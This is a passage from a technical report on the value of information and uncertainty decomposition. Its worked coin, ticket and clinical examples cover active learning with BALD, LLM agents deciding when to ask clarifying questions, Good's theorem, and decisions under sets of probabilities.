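Labelling whatever the model is least sure about, without separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, can lead a builder to choose the wrong data, as five coins show. The last column gives the EVSI of one trial toss for a bettor who faces the same £100 bet as before.

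| Possible biases | Total entropy | Expected entropy given the bias | Information gain | EVSI of one toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for certain | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | £0 |
| 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.993 | 0.802 | 0.191 | £8 |
| 0.95 or 0.55 | 0.811 | 0.640 | 0.172 | £0 |
| 0.8 or 0.6 | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.035 | £0 |
| 0.6 or 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.029 | £2 |

The coin known to be fair ties for the highest total entropy, but we learn nothing from tossing it. Its entropy will still be one bit after a thousand tosses, so a builder who ranks by total entropy will keep requesting more tosses. A smudged digit that half of all annotators read as a 1 and half as a 7 presents the same problem. Houlsby and colleagues mention demonstrations in which this kind of learner repeatedly queries noisy regions or points near the boundary between classes. The BALD score avoids the problem because it subtracts the entropy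 that comes from noise.

The builder cannot tell from information gain alone whether the information would change a decision. If a coin's bias is either 0.8 or 0.6, a toss provides 0.035 bits, but the bettor will bet regardless of the result. Information gain can even rank tosses in the wrong order. A coin with a bias of either 0.95 or 0.55 has about six times the information gain of a coin with a bias of either 0.6 or 0.4, but only the second is worth paying to toss.

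### Starting from the loss

Suppose a forecaster must state a probability for heads, and their loss is −log₂ of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains that the expected loss of the best forecast is then the Shannon entropy. Learning whether the bias is 0.8 or 0.6 would reduce the forecaster's expected loss from 0.881 to 0.846 bits. This reduction of 0.035 bits is the forecaster's expected value of the perfect model (EVPM), so the BALD score is a value of information for one particular loss.

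For other losses, Bickford Smith and colleagues write h for the expected loss of the best action and define the expected uncertainty reduction as

EUR(π, m) = h(now) − E[ h(after m new observations) ].

Here π (pi) is the builder's policy for gathering data. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the EUR with unlimited data, so it depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy. A hospital that buys labels only for scans of adults may stay uncertain about children however many it buys, while another hospital with the same model but a different policy could remove that uncertainty.

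The builder cannot see future data, so in practice they have to simulate it from the current model. They usually also assume that the model will learn by Bayes' rule. Under these two assumptions, EUR is the EVSI written with losses instead of utilities. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating EUR for a realistic number of observations and paying less attention to the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, since nobody has infinite data.

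### A poor estimate that chooses good data

Simulating from the current model can give badly wrong results when the model has seen little data. Suppose a forecaster considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely, the coin is fair, and the first toss lands heads. The forecaster now gives heads a probability of two thirds, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. The BALD score is 0.197 bits, so the forecaster expects unlimited further tosses to reduce the entropy to about 0.721 bits. Because the coin is fair, the entropy will instead rise to one bit.

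More tosses would still help this forecaster. On a fair coin, the expected log loss is 1.085 bits per toss if the forecaster gives heads a probability of two thirds, and one bit if it gives one half. The forecasts therefore improve as the forecaster becomes less certain. For this reason, Bickford Smith and colleagues warn against confusing a model's uncertainty with its performance, and recommend testing performance against outside data. After a hundred tosses split evenly between heads and tails, the BALD score is only 0.007 bits and the error has almost disappeared.

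Their own tests used two models simple enough for exact calculation, one for tosses of a fair coin and one for draws from a normal distribution. They trained each on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, with 50 random repeats. They compared the BALD score with the true values of two quantities: how much the entropy of the predictions would fall after unlimited data, and how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters on average. With few observations, the score could be a poor estimate of the long-run fall in entropy. It was closer to the information from the next observation.

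They also ran active-learning experiments in which total entropy, which treats all the uncertainty as reducible, estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty more accurately than the BALD score did. Even so, models performed better when trained on data chosen by BALD than on data chosen by total entropy.

Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest that this is because active learning proceeds in short steps, though they don't claim that this holds in every setting. The builder buys a few labels, retrains the model and chooses again, so the gain from the next few labels matters more than the gain from infinitely many. They also note that a builder can often do better by seeking information about predictions instead of parameters. A trial toss of the coin with a bias of 0.8 or 0.3 provides 0.191 bits about the bias, but reduces the entropy of the next toss by only 0.046 bits. In a large network, a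 label could provide a lot of information about parameters that barely affect any prediction the user needs.

### The case for the usual split

Houlsby and colleagues gave reasons for not choosing data by expected loss. The builder may not know the loss in advance, or may want a model that performs well under many losses. A hospital might use the same labelled scans for screening this year and for planning surgery later. Expected loss can also be very slow to compute. In their experiments, BALD compared well with methods that were given the loss, and took much less computing time.

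Even a rough split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can help a builder decide how to improve a model. *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) gives the usual argument that more data will not help if the uncertainty is mainly aleatoric, while better data or a better model could help if it is mainly epistemic. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) defends using information gain for its "strong conceptual foundation and practical success", but accepts that it has drawbacks and that the two kinds of uncertainty often cannot be separated cleanly.

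Information gain is not highest under complete ignorance, a drawback that *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) includes in a list of known objections. Someone who considers every bias equally likely gains 0.279 bits from a toss, while someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails gains one bit, despite knowing much more about it. This ranking is odd for a measure of ignorance but right for a buyer of labels, because one toss would settle everything about the second coin. A more serious objection for buyers, from the same list, is that existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty become almost useless when there is a fair amount of noise. The paper instead splits the variance of each label, as in the coin's 0.0625 and 0.185.

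In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) examine two further problems: in practice the two parts of the entropy rise and fall together, and the epistemic part shrinks as models get larger. They trace some of this to the small number of models in an ensemble. Suppose that two models give a class an average probability of 0.95. Their probabilities differ most when one is 1 and the other is 0.9. The aleatoric part is then 0.235 bits and the epistemic part only 0.052 bits, and the epistemic part is even smaller if the two probabilities are closer. Twenty models could reach the same average with nineteen giving a probability of 1 and one giving 0, which would make all the uncertainty epistemic. Christensen and colleagues find that larger ensembles reduce the problem, but the builder has to train and run more models.

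### New kinds of input

Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* that a builder who finds mostly aleatoric uncertainty may still be able to reduce it by collecting a different kind of data. For example, a DNA sequence can distinguish two insect species that look alike, while more photographs may never do so. In the terms used for the reactor weld, the uncertainty is aleatoric for someone who has only a camera and epistemic for someone who can also sequence DNA before deciding.

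Adding a new kind of input cannot raise the expected entropy of the label for a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The entropy falls by exactly the information the new input gives about the label beyond what the old inputs gave. More labelled examples instead reduce the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Hoarau and colleagues approximate this part by dividing the variance of each class's probability by its average, summing over the classes and halving the total. For the coin with a bias of 0.8 or 0.3, this gives 0.126 nats, or 0.182 bits, close to the exact 0.191 bits. The variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so the epistemic part does too.

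Their procedure for a new case has four steps:

1. Predict the class from the cheapest kind of input, and list the classes that remain plausible. The method sets the length of the list so that it contains the right class with a chosen frequency, such as 95 per cent.
2. If the list has only one class, accept it.
3. If it has more, compare the two kinds of uncertainty. When the epistemic part is at least as large, buy labels for similar cases and retrain the model. When the aleatoric part is larger, measure the next kind of input for this case.
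4. Repeat until one class remains or there is nothing left to measure.

In a test with ten classes of insects, a model that used photographs and locations was 59.0 per cent accurate after 20,000 training examples, while a model that used DNA reached 84.5 per cent after 1,000. The DNA model accepted 2,353 of 4,000 test cases and was right on 97.8 per cent of them. The photograph and location model accepted 327 and was right on 89.9 per cent, below the 95 per cent target. This is possible because the procedure guarantees the target only on average over all cases, not for the cases it accepts.

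Hoarau and colleagues also tried to identify eight diagnoses from hospital records. The table gives the percentage of patients with each condition that the model found as they added kinds of data:

| Diagnosis | Basic record | With laboratory tests | With microbial cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoholic cirrhosis | 1% | 59% | 62% |
| End-stage kidney disease | 1% | 65% | 64% |
| *E. coli* infection | 0% | 2% | 40% |
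| *Pseudomonas* infection | 0% | 1% | 30% |
| High blood lipids | 77% | 66% | 67% |

Laboratory tests greatly improved detection of liver and kidney disease but barely improved detection of the two infections, for which the model needed cultures. Detection of high blood lipids fell from 77 to 66 per cent with more data. This drop is consistent with the theorem, which concerns average uncertainty under the true probabilities, not a trained model's success in detecting each disease. Overall accuracy reached only about 50 per cent, so these models are far from ready for clinical use.

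The third step compares two quantities in bits and leaves out prices, which is a weakness in a rule for spending money. Labels improve the model for every future case, while a DNA sequence helps to identify only one insect. If each misidentified insect costs £10, raising accuracy from 59.0 to 84.5 per cent is worth £2.55 per insect, so sequencing is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. A set of labels could cost much more and still be better value if the builder expects thousands of insects. The comparison can also be biased against labels in a small ensemble. With two models and an average probability of 0.7 for one of two classes, the aleatoric part is always larger, so the rule would never lead the builder to buy more labels.

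### Uncertainty outside the parameters

Ambiguous requests are another source of uncertainty for large language models, and more training may not remove it. Suppose a user asks for the population of Georgia, and the model has learned the figures for both the country and the American state but assigns equal probability to the two meanings. Its answer has an entropy of one bit, none of which comes from uncertainty about the model's parameters. Asking the user which Georgia they mean would remove this uncertainty.

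Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose calling any uncertainty epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it. An experiment here can be a change to the prompt, a few worked examples, a search for documents or a question to the user. With x for the request, y for the answer and C for the added context, the reducible part is

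H[ y | x ] − E[ H[ y | x, C ] ].

This is the BALD formula with context in place of parameters. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that some earlier researchers calculated the same difference for clarifying questions but called it aleatoric because the ambiguity was in the data. Those researchers were therefore proposing to reduce an uncertainty that is irreducible by definition. The broader definition matches the one Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen proposed for engineers, and it lets a developer compare very different remedies in the same unit.

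Questions are still scored in bits, so a question can score well even if its answer would make no difference to the user. If someone wants to know only whether Georgia has more than a million people, the answer is yes for both the country and the US state. The assistant should reply without asking which one they mean, even though it is just as unsure.

### Agents that decide whether to ask

A language model working as an agent, such as one that books flights or edits files, needs to ask enough questions to avoid mistakes without annoying the user. The idea of choosing questions by their decision value predates these agents. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) describes a neural network that ranks clarification questions about a written post by how useful the possible answers would be.

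Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, apply a similar rule to software commands with missing details. Their agent lists the commands that the user might have meant and gives each a probability. The value of a question is

E[ highest probability after the answer ] − highest probability now.

They call this "EVPI", but it is the value of a single answer. In this report's terms, it is an expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) if the answer settles a detail exactly and an EVSI otherwise. The utility is 1 if the agent carries out the right command and 0 if not.

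Suppose a user asks an agent for a flight to London, which could mean any of five airports and either of two cabin classes. The agent treats the ten combinations as equally likely, so acting now gives it a 10 per cent chance of being right. Knowing the airport would raise this to 50 per cent, a gain of 0.4, while knowing the cabin would raise it to only 20 per cent, a gain of 0.1, so the agent asks about the airport. Each question's score is its gain minus a penalty for each time the agent has already asked about the same detail. The agent stops asking when the best remaining score is less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely combination.

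Suri and colleagues built a test of 716 tasks, with a language model playing the user. On ambiguous requests, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, the main results were:

| Method | Correct commands | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer | 59.7% | 1.39 |
| Prompting with details of the software | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| Entropy of possible solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 |

The agent asked fewer questions and made fewer mistakes. However, it still asked 1.08 questions per task when the request already contained everything it needed, so it must often have overestimated what questions were worth. The utility of 0 or 1 also treats the wrong cabin as just as bad as the wrong airport.

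Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information: A Framework for Human-Agent Communication*, take into account how much a correct answer is worth. In their tests, a correct guess of an animal is worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10. If a question would raise the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 65 per cent in both tasks, it is worth 0.05 for the animal and 0.5 for the diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.1 per question, the agent should ask only about the diagnosis, even though both questions might provide the same number of bits.

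The agent matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 settings. This was a demanding comparison, because Dong and colleagues tuned the alternatives separately for each cost and did not tune the agent. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rewards on a mixture of animals and diagnoses were:

| Cost of a question | Agent using value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
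| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

At the highest cost, the best alternative was to ask nothing, for a reward of 0. An agent with accurate estimates would also have asked nothing, so the loss of 0.96 suggests that this agent overestimated the value of its questions, possibly because it picks the best of several noisy estimates, as a simulation with too few inner draws does. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals.

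Other developers still choose questions by information. For example, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly. Their agent generates several possible meanings of the user's request, simulates the user's replies and estimates how much better its final answer would be. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of reading and answering the question. They also tested a version that used the same procedure to maximize information gain minus that burden, and another that asked until its entropy was low enough.

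On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini, the two versions based on uncertainty answered about as accurately as the one that used the value of information, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users can correct a wrong answer afterwards, asking a question beforehand is worth less, because the correction also provides information. In a test with a smaller model, only the agent that used the value of information responded to this possibility by requiring fewer questions and corrections in total.

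In simulated household tasks, such as cooking breakfast for someone with unstated preferences, the value-of-information agent satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. An agent trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent, while asking about five times as many questions. The value-of-information agent also did about 6 percentage points better than one that always asked. It must have used the answers better, because a decision-maker who uses free answers well cannot expect to do worse with more of them. The comparison on factual questions is therefore stronger evidence for the rule itself.

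All three teams relied on simulated users, or on fixed records and scores, so none measured how much a question annoys a real person. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent looks only one question ahead. It can therefore miss questions that are useful only together. In the earlier bet on whether two hidden coins match, such an agent would assign zero value to looking under either cup alone, and so would miss that looking under both is worth £50.

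## When the decision-maker has no single probability: information that can be worth less than nothing

In the earlier examples, a decision-maker could pay too much for information but could not expect to lose by getting it free. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) mentions earlier versions by Frank Ramsey, Leonard Savage, and Raiffa and Schlaifer. The proof assumes that the decision-maker assigns a single probability to each event. Some researchers think a person who knows very little should not do this, and free information can harm a decision-maker who does not.

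### Why free information cannot hurt

Let a* be the option that the decision-maker would choose now, with expected utility V₀, and let z be the result of a study. After seeing z, they choose the option with the highest expected utility given z. Since a* is still available,

maxₐ E[ u(a, θ, y) | z ] ≥ E[ u(a*, θ, y) | z ].

This is true for every possible result. Averaged over all of them, the right-hand side becomes the expected utility of a* before the study, which is V₀. Therefore

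E[ maxₐ E[ u(a, θ, y) | z ] ] ≥ V₀.

The difference between the two sides is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), so the EVSI cannot be negative. It is positive if there is some chance of a result that would make another option strictly better than a*. The EVSI is an average over possible results, and a single result can still lower the expected gain. When the trial toss in the first section landed tails, the bettor's expected gain fell from £10 to nothing.

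The argument relies on five assumptions:

- The decision-maker has one probability distribution.
- They update it by Bayes' rule.
- They maximize expected utility, both now and after the study.
- Learning the result leaves the options and the utility of each outcome unchanged.
- The decision to learn does not change the probability of anything that affects the outcome.

The fourth assumption requires more than that the information costs no money. Bradley and Steele imagine someone choosing between a walk and reading *Murder on the Orient Express*, who is then offered the murderer's name. Learning it would spoil the book, so the information is not free in Good's sense. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld discussed a similar case in 2008.

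### One probability or a set of them

The case against the first assumption is that a probability distribution commits whoever uses it to claims the evidence may not support. Suppose we know only that two quantities each lie between 0 and 1. A common practice is to treat every value as equally likely and the two quantities as independent, which makes the probability that their sum exceeds 1.8 exactly 2 per cent. But we have no evidence for equal likelihood or independence, and the two ranges alone are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

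The risk analyst Scott Ferson objects to this practice in an email exchange published with Kaizer's *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2020). Ferson would use ordinary probability for aleatoric uncertainty, but thinks that much epistemic uncertainty calls for ranges. One way to do this is to replace the single distribution with the set of all distributions that the evidence allows.

O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) reply that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. They think problems that give only ranges don't represent what experts can realistically provide. They accept that experts' statements are imprecise, but they measure that imprecision with Bayesian methods. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) note, for example, that an expert usually gives only a few facts about a distribution, such as its median, and that many distributions fit those facts. A Bayesian can assign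 probabilities to those distributions and average over them, just as the bettor averaged biases of 0.8 and 0.3 to get 0.55. The result is a single distribution, so Good's proof applies to it.

Ullrika Sahlin, another participant in the exchange, takes a position between the two. Sahlin would start with a subjective probability, widen it into a range if the assessment is in doubt, and narrow the range towards a single number as knowledge accumulates.

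Someone with a set of probabilities also needs a new rule for choosing, because each option has a range of expected utilities. A well-known rule, called Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. It might suit a regulator who wants a guarantee that holds under every distribution the evidence allows.

### Two coins and a ticket

Suppose a ticket costs £0.40 and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads. Buying it is worth 0.5 × £1 − £0.40 = £0.10. A second coin, tossed independently, lands heads with an unknown probability q, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Before deciding whether to buy the ticket, the chooser can find out for free whether the two coins match.

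The chance of a match is 0.5 × q + 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5, whatever q is. The chance that the fair coin landed heads and the coins match is 0.5 × q. By Bayes' rule,

P(heads | match) = 0.5q ÷ 0.5 = q,

P(heads | no match) = 0.5(1 − q) ÷ 0.5 = 1 − q.

The chooser was sure the chance of heads was one half. After either report, that chance could be anything from 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation, and here the chooser knows in advance that it will happen.

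After a match, the ticket is worth q − £0.40, which ranges from −£0.40 to £0.60, and the range is the same after a mismatch. A worst-case chooser declines the ticket in either case, because the £0 from declining is better than −£0.40. Without the report, they would have bought the ticket for an expected gain of £0.10. If they foresee this, they will pay up to £0.10 not to hear the report, so its value to them is −£0.10.

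Nobody with a single prior is in this position. Let m be the prior's average value of q. The chance of heads is then m after a match and 1 − m after a mismatch, and the value of the report is

0.5 × max(0, m − 0.40) + 0.5 × max(0, 0.60 − m) − 0.10.

| Average bias m | After a match | After a mismatch | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decline | Buy | £0.20 |
| 0.3 | Decline | Buy | £0.05 |
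| 0.5 | Buy | Buy | £0 |
| 0.7 | Buy | Decline | £0.05 |
| 1 | Buy | Decline | £0.20 |

The report's value is zero for any m between 0.4 and 0.6 and positive outside that range. Someone who held any single prior in the set would therefore accept the report, and under some of those priors would pay for it, but a decision-maker who chooses by the worst case over the whole set pays to avoid it.

Bradley and Steele, whose own example uses urns of marbles, explain the conflict by comparing the set of probabilities to a committee. One member is certain that the second coin lands heads, and wants to buy the ticket only after a match. Another is certain that it lands tails, and wants to buy only after a mismatch. Each would value the report at £0.20 if they could choose alone. But the committee follows its most pessimistic member, so it will decline after either report. Both members can predict this,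 so both vote not to hear the report.

Whether the report does harm depends on the width of the range. If the chooser knew that q was between 0.4 and 0.6, the ticket would be worth at least £0 after either report, so the report would do no harm. More research could even make the report useful. Someone who had learned that q was 0.8 would gain £0.10 from hearing whether the coins matched.

### Committing in advance or changing the rule

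The worst-case chooser loses because they apply the rule again after hearing the report. If they chose a complete plan beforehand, they could compare "buy whatever the report", which guarantees an expected £0.10, with "buy only after a match", which could be worth as little as −£0.20. They would choose the first plan, so the report would be worth zero. Iskandar proves more generally that information never has negative value for a worst-case chooser who selects a plan in advance, provided that plans which ignore the result are allowed. If the chooser has to respond to the result, the value can be negative.

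Iskandar adds that research funders should be safe because they are normally free not to act on inconclusive evidence, but that freedom may not be enough. The worst-case chooser was free to buy the ticket after either report, and declined. To be safe, they would have to commit to the plan in advance. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus having his crew tie him to the mast before the sirens began to sing. A health service could make a similar commitment by publishing, before a trial starts, which results would change its policy.

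Without such a commitment, the chooser may pay to avoid information. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of slides from a summer school on imprecise probability, includes an even-money bet of $1 on an event like the match between two coins. The chooser can take the bet at once for a fee of 25 cents, or watch the fair coin land and then either take the bet without a fee or pay 50 cents to avoid it. A worst-case chooser who watched the coin would pay the 50 cents, because the bet's expected loss could then be as high as $1. They therefore pay 25 cents to bet without watching. If they could commit to taking the bet after watching, they would pay no fee.

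Grünwald and Halpern argue instead, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, that someone with a set of probabilities may do better to ignore information, even when it is relevant, to avoid dilation. In the ticket example, the chooser would buy as if nobody had mentioned the second coin. This works well there, but a chooser who ignored every report would lose the benefit of the useful ones.

The chooser can instead keep the set and change the rule, picking the option with the smallest possible maximum regret. Regret is the amount by which an option falls short of the best one for a given q. After either report, the largest possible regret is £0.40 for buying the ticket and £0.60 for declining it. The chooser therefore buys whichever report arrives, and loses nothing by hearing it.

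Bradley and Steele prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if another has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. After the report, both buying and declining are permissible, because each has higher expected utility under some of the distributions. Before the report, the committee member who is certain that the second coin lands heads does not know whether the committee will buy or decline. For this member, hearing the report could be worth −£0.20, £0, £0.10 or £0.30, depending on what the committee does after each possible report. Refusing to hear it is worth £0.10, which is neither clearly better nor clearly worse, so the chooser may listen or refuse.

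They prove that this rule never requires anyone to avoid free information. For any distribution in the set, the choices that are best under it after each result remain permissible. By Good's theorem, making those choices is at least as good under that distribution as choosing without the information. Refusing to learn is therefore never better under every distribution.

The permissive rule still allows someone to pay to avoid information, and Bradley and Steele argue that no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can forbid this in every case. They regard giving up sets of probabilities as a last resort. Someone who agrees with O'Hagan and Oakley could draw the opposite conclusion, since a single prior removes the problem. However, a single prior also gives a definite answer that the evidence may not support. A chooser who sets m at 0.7 values the report at £0.05, and one who sets it at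 0.5 values it at nothing, although neither has any evidence about the second coin.

### When rivals know that you know

Information can also harm people who have a single prior and maximize expected utility, if the fifth assumption fails. In one of SIPTA's examples, a person earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two states is true, and considers the first state 75 per cent likely. If making an observation would lower that probability to 60 per cent, and the observation is uninformative, then observing reduces the person's expected earnings by 0.15. An inspector may face this problem if tenants change their behaviour when they hear that an inspection is coming.

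Rivals can cause the same effect. The slides use a game from a textbook by the economist Martin Osborne, in which two players choose at the same time. The first player chooses between a safe option, which pays 1, and a risky one, which pays 2 if the second player cooperates and nothing otherwise. The second player can cooperate for a payoff of 2 or pick one of two boxes. One box pays 3 and the other pays nothing, as decided by a fair coin toss beforehand. If the first player chooses the safe option, all the second player's payoffs shrink to a tenth (the textbook allows any fraction up to a half).

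If the second player does not know which box pays, picking one is worth 1.5 on average, so cooperating is better. The first player anticipates this and takes the risky option, and both receive 2. If the second player learns which box pays, they will pick it, so a first player who knows the second has this information chooses the safe option.

| What the second player knows | First player's choice | First player receives | Second player receives |
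|---|---|---|---|
| Not which box pays | Risky | 2 | 2 |
| Which box pays, openly | Safe | 1 | 0.3 |
| Which box pays, in secret | Risky | 0 | 3 |

Learning openly lowers the second player's payoff by 1.7, while learning in secret raises it by 1. The information is the same in both cases, so the harm comes entirely from the first player's reaction. This harm does not contradict Good's theorem, because the decision to learn changes how likely the first player is to take the risky option. Both players would prefer the second to remain ignorant, and the second would give up as much as 1.7 for a credible way to do so.

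*On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions*, a note in *Operations Research*, similarly concludes that acquiring information publicly can change the buyer's prior judgements so much that the information has negative value. In Howard's example of the company and the clairvoyant, competitors who heard about the purchase might lower their bids, and the company would have to subtract the expected loss from the value of the forecast. The barriers and the Swiss repository do not have this problem, because rivers and glaciers do not react to a survey.

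### A range of values for the same research

An analyst who has only a set of distributions can calculate the value of information in two ways. Iskandar distinguishes them because they answer different questions.

The first way is to report the lowest and highest ordinary values. For the expected value of the perfect model (EVPM), this gives the range

from min EVPM(P) to max EVPM(P), over every distribution P in the set.

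The range measures how far the usual answer depends on the choice of distribution. It is not a rule for making decisions.

The second way is to fix a rule for choosing and calculate how much information improves the result by the standard of that rule. For a worst-case chooser, with u(a, θ) already averaged over chance, the value of learning θ is

min E[ maxₐ u(a, θ) ] − maxₐ min E[ u(a, θ) ],

where each minimum is over the distributions in the set. The two minima can come from different distributions, so this value need not equal the EVPM under any single one.

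For a worst-case chooser, the value of information can even exceed its value under every probability they consider possible. In Iskandar's smallest example, a person chooses between two options. In one state, the first option pays 1 and the second pays −1, and in the other state the payoffs are reversed. The probability of each state could be anything from 0 to 1. Under any single probability, knowing the state is worth between 0 and 1. The worst-case chooser can guarantee only −1 without the information and 1 with it, so they value it at 2. If they could choose by tossing a fair coin, they could guarantee an average of 0 without the information, and its value would fall to 1.

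The ends of the range can be hard to find. Suppose one expert is certain that the coin in the first section has a bias of 0.8, and another is certain that it is 0.3. For either expert, learning the bias is worth nothing. For someone who gives the first expert's view probability w, it is worth the smaller of £60 × w and £40 × (1 − w). This value is highest, at £24, when w is 0.4 and the bettor is indifferent between betting and declining. An analyst who calculated the value only for the two experts would report zero as the top of the range instead of £24.

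Iskandar proves that this pattern holds for the EVPM in general. If a set consists of a list of distributions and all their mixtures, the lowest EVPM always belongs to a distribution on the list, but the highest may belong to a mixture, which the analyst can find by linear programming. For the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) and the EVSI, either end of the range can belong to a mixture. For example, the report about the two coins is worth £0.20 if the second coin always lands heads or always lands tails, but nothing for priors in the middle. An analyst who tried only the two extremes would miss this.

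### When the price falls inside the range

Iskandar's main example compares standard care for the side effects of chemotherapy with a drug that makes hospital admission less likely. A health service would pay £20,000 for a year of life in full health. The evidence supports three estimates of the drug's effect, two of the risk of admission without it, and two of the risk of death in hospital. Combining these estimates gives twelve distributions, and Iskandar also includes all their mixtures.

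Under the reference distribution, the drug is worth about £150 more per patient than standard care, and the EVPM is about £329. Of the twelve distributions, the drug is better under those that use only the trial's estimate of its effect, and standard care is better under those that use a more conservative estimate. Across the whole set, which includes mixtures of the twelve, the EVPM ranges from £84 to £514. The maximum occurs under a mixture that makes the two treatments equally good; the highest EVPM among the original twelve is £349. For a decision-maker who chooses by the worst case, perfect information is worth about £189.

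Iskandar compares the range with three possible prices per patient. The fourth column applies the £189 to the same prices:

| Price per patient | Reference distribution | Whole range | Worst-case chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile under every distribution | Worthwhile |
| £250 | Worthwhile | Depends on the distribution | Not worthwhile |
| £800 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile under any distribution | Not worthwhile |

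A single distribution is most misleading in the middle row, where it gives a definite answer that the evidence does not support. When the price falls inside the range, Iskandar advises reporting that the conclusion depends on the assumptions, and giving the reference value, both ends of the range and the assumptions behind each end. The analyst should also refine the calculation if an end is close to the price. A funder who needs a yes or no has to adopt a decision rule, and should do so before seeing the results. If somebody can defend weights for the competing distributions, the funder can use them to average the distributions and return to the ordinary calculation.

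These conclusions apply to perfect information. For a trial with 2,000 patients in each arm, Iskandar estimates an EVSI of about £78 to £339 under the twelve distributions. At a cost of £50 per patient, the trial therefore looks worthwhile under all twelve, but a mixture of the distributions could have a lower EVSI than any one of them.

Whether the research is worth its price also depends on which set of distributions the analyst chooses. At £400, it would not be worthwhile under any of the twelve distributions, but it would be under some mixtures of them. A funder who treats the twelve as rival theories, only one of which can be right, could therefore reject the research, but a funder who thinks it reasonable to be unsure between them could not do so on these figures alone.

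In this example, most of the disagreement is over how much weight to give the trial's estimate of the drug's effect. Before paying £250 per patient for new data, the health service could ask experts to examine why the three estimates differ. If they ruled out the conservative estimate, for instance, the range would narrow, and the decision about further research might become clear at much lower cost.
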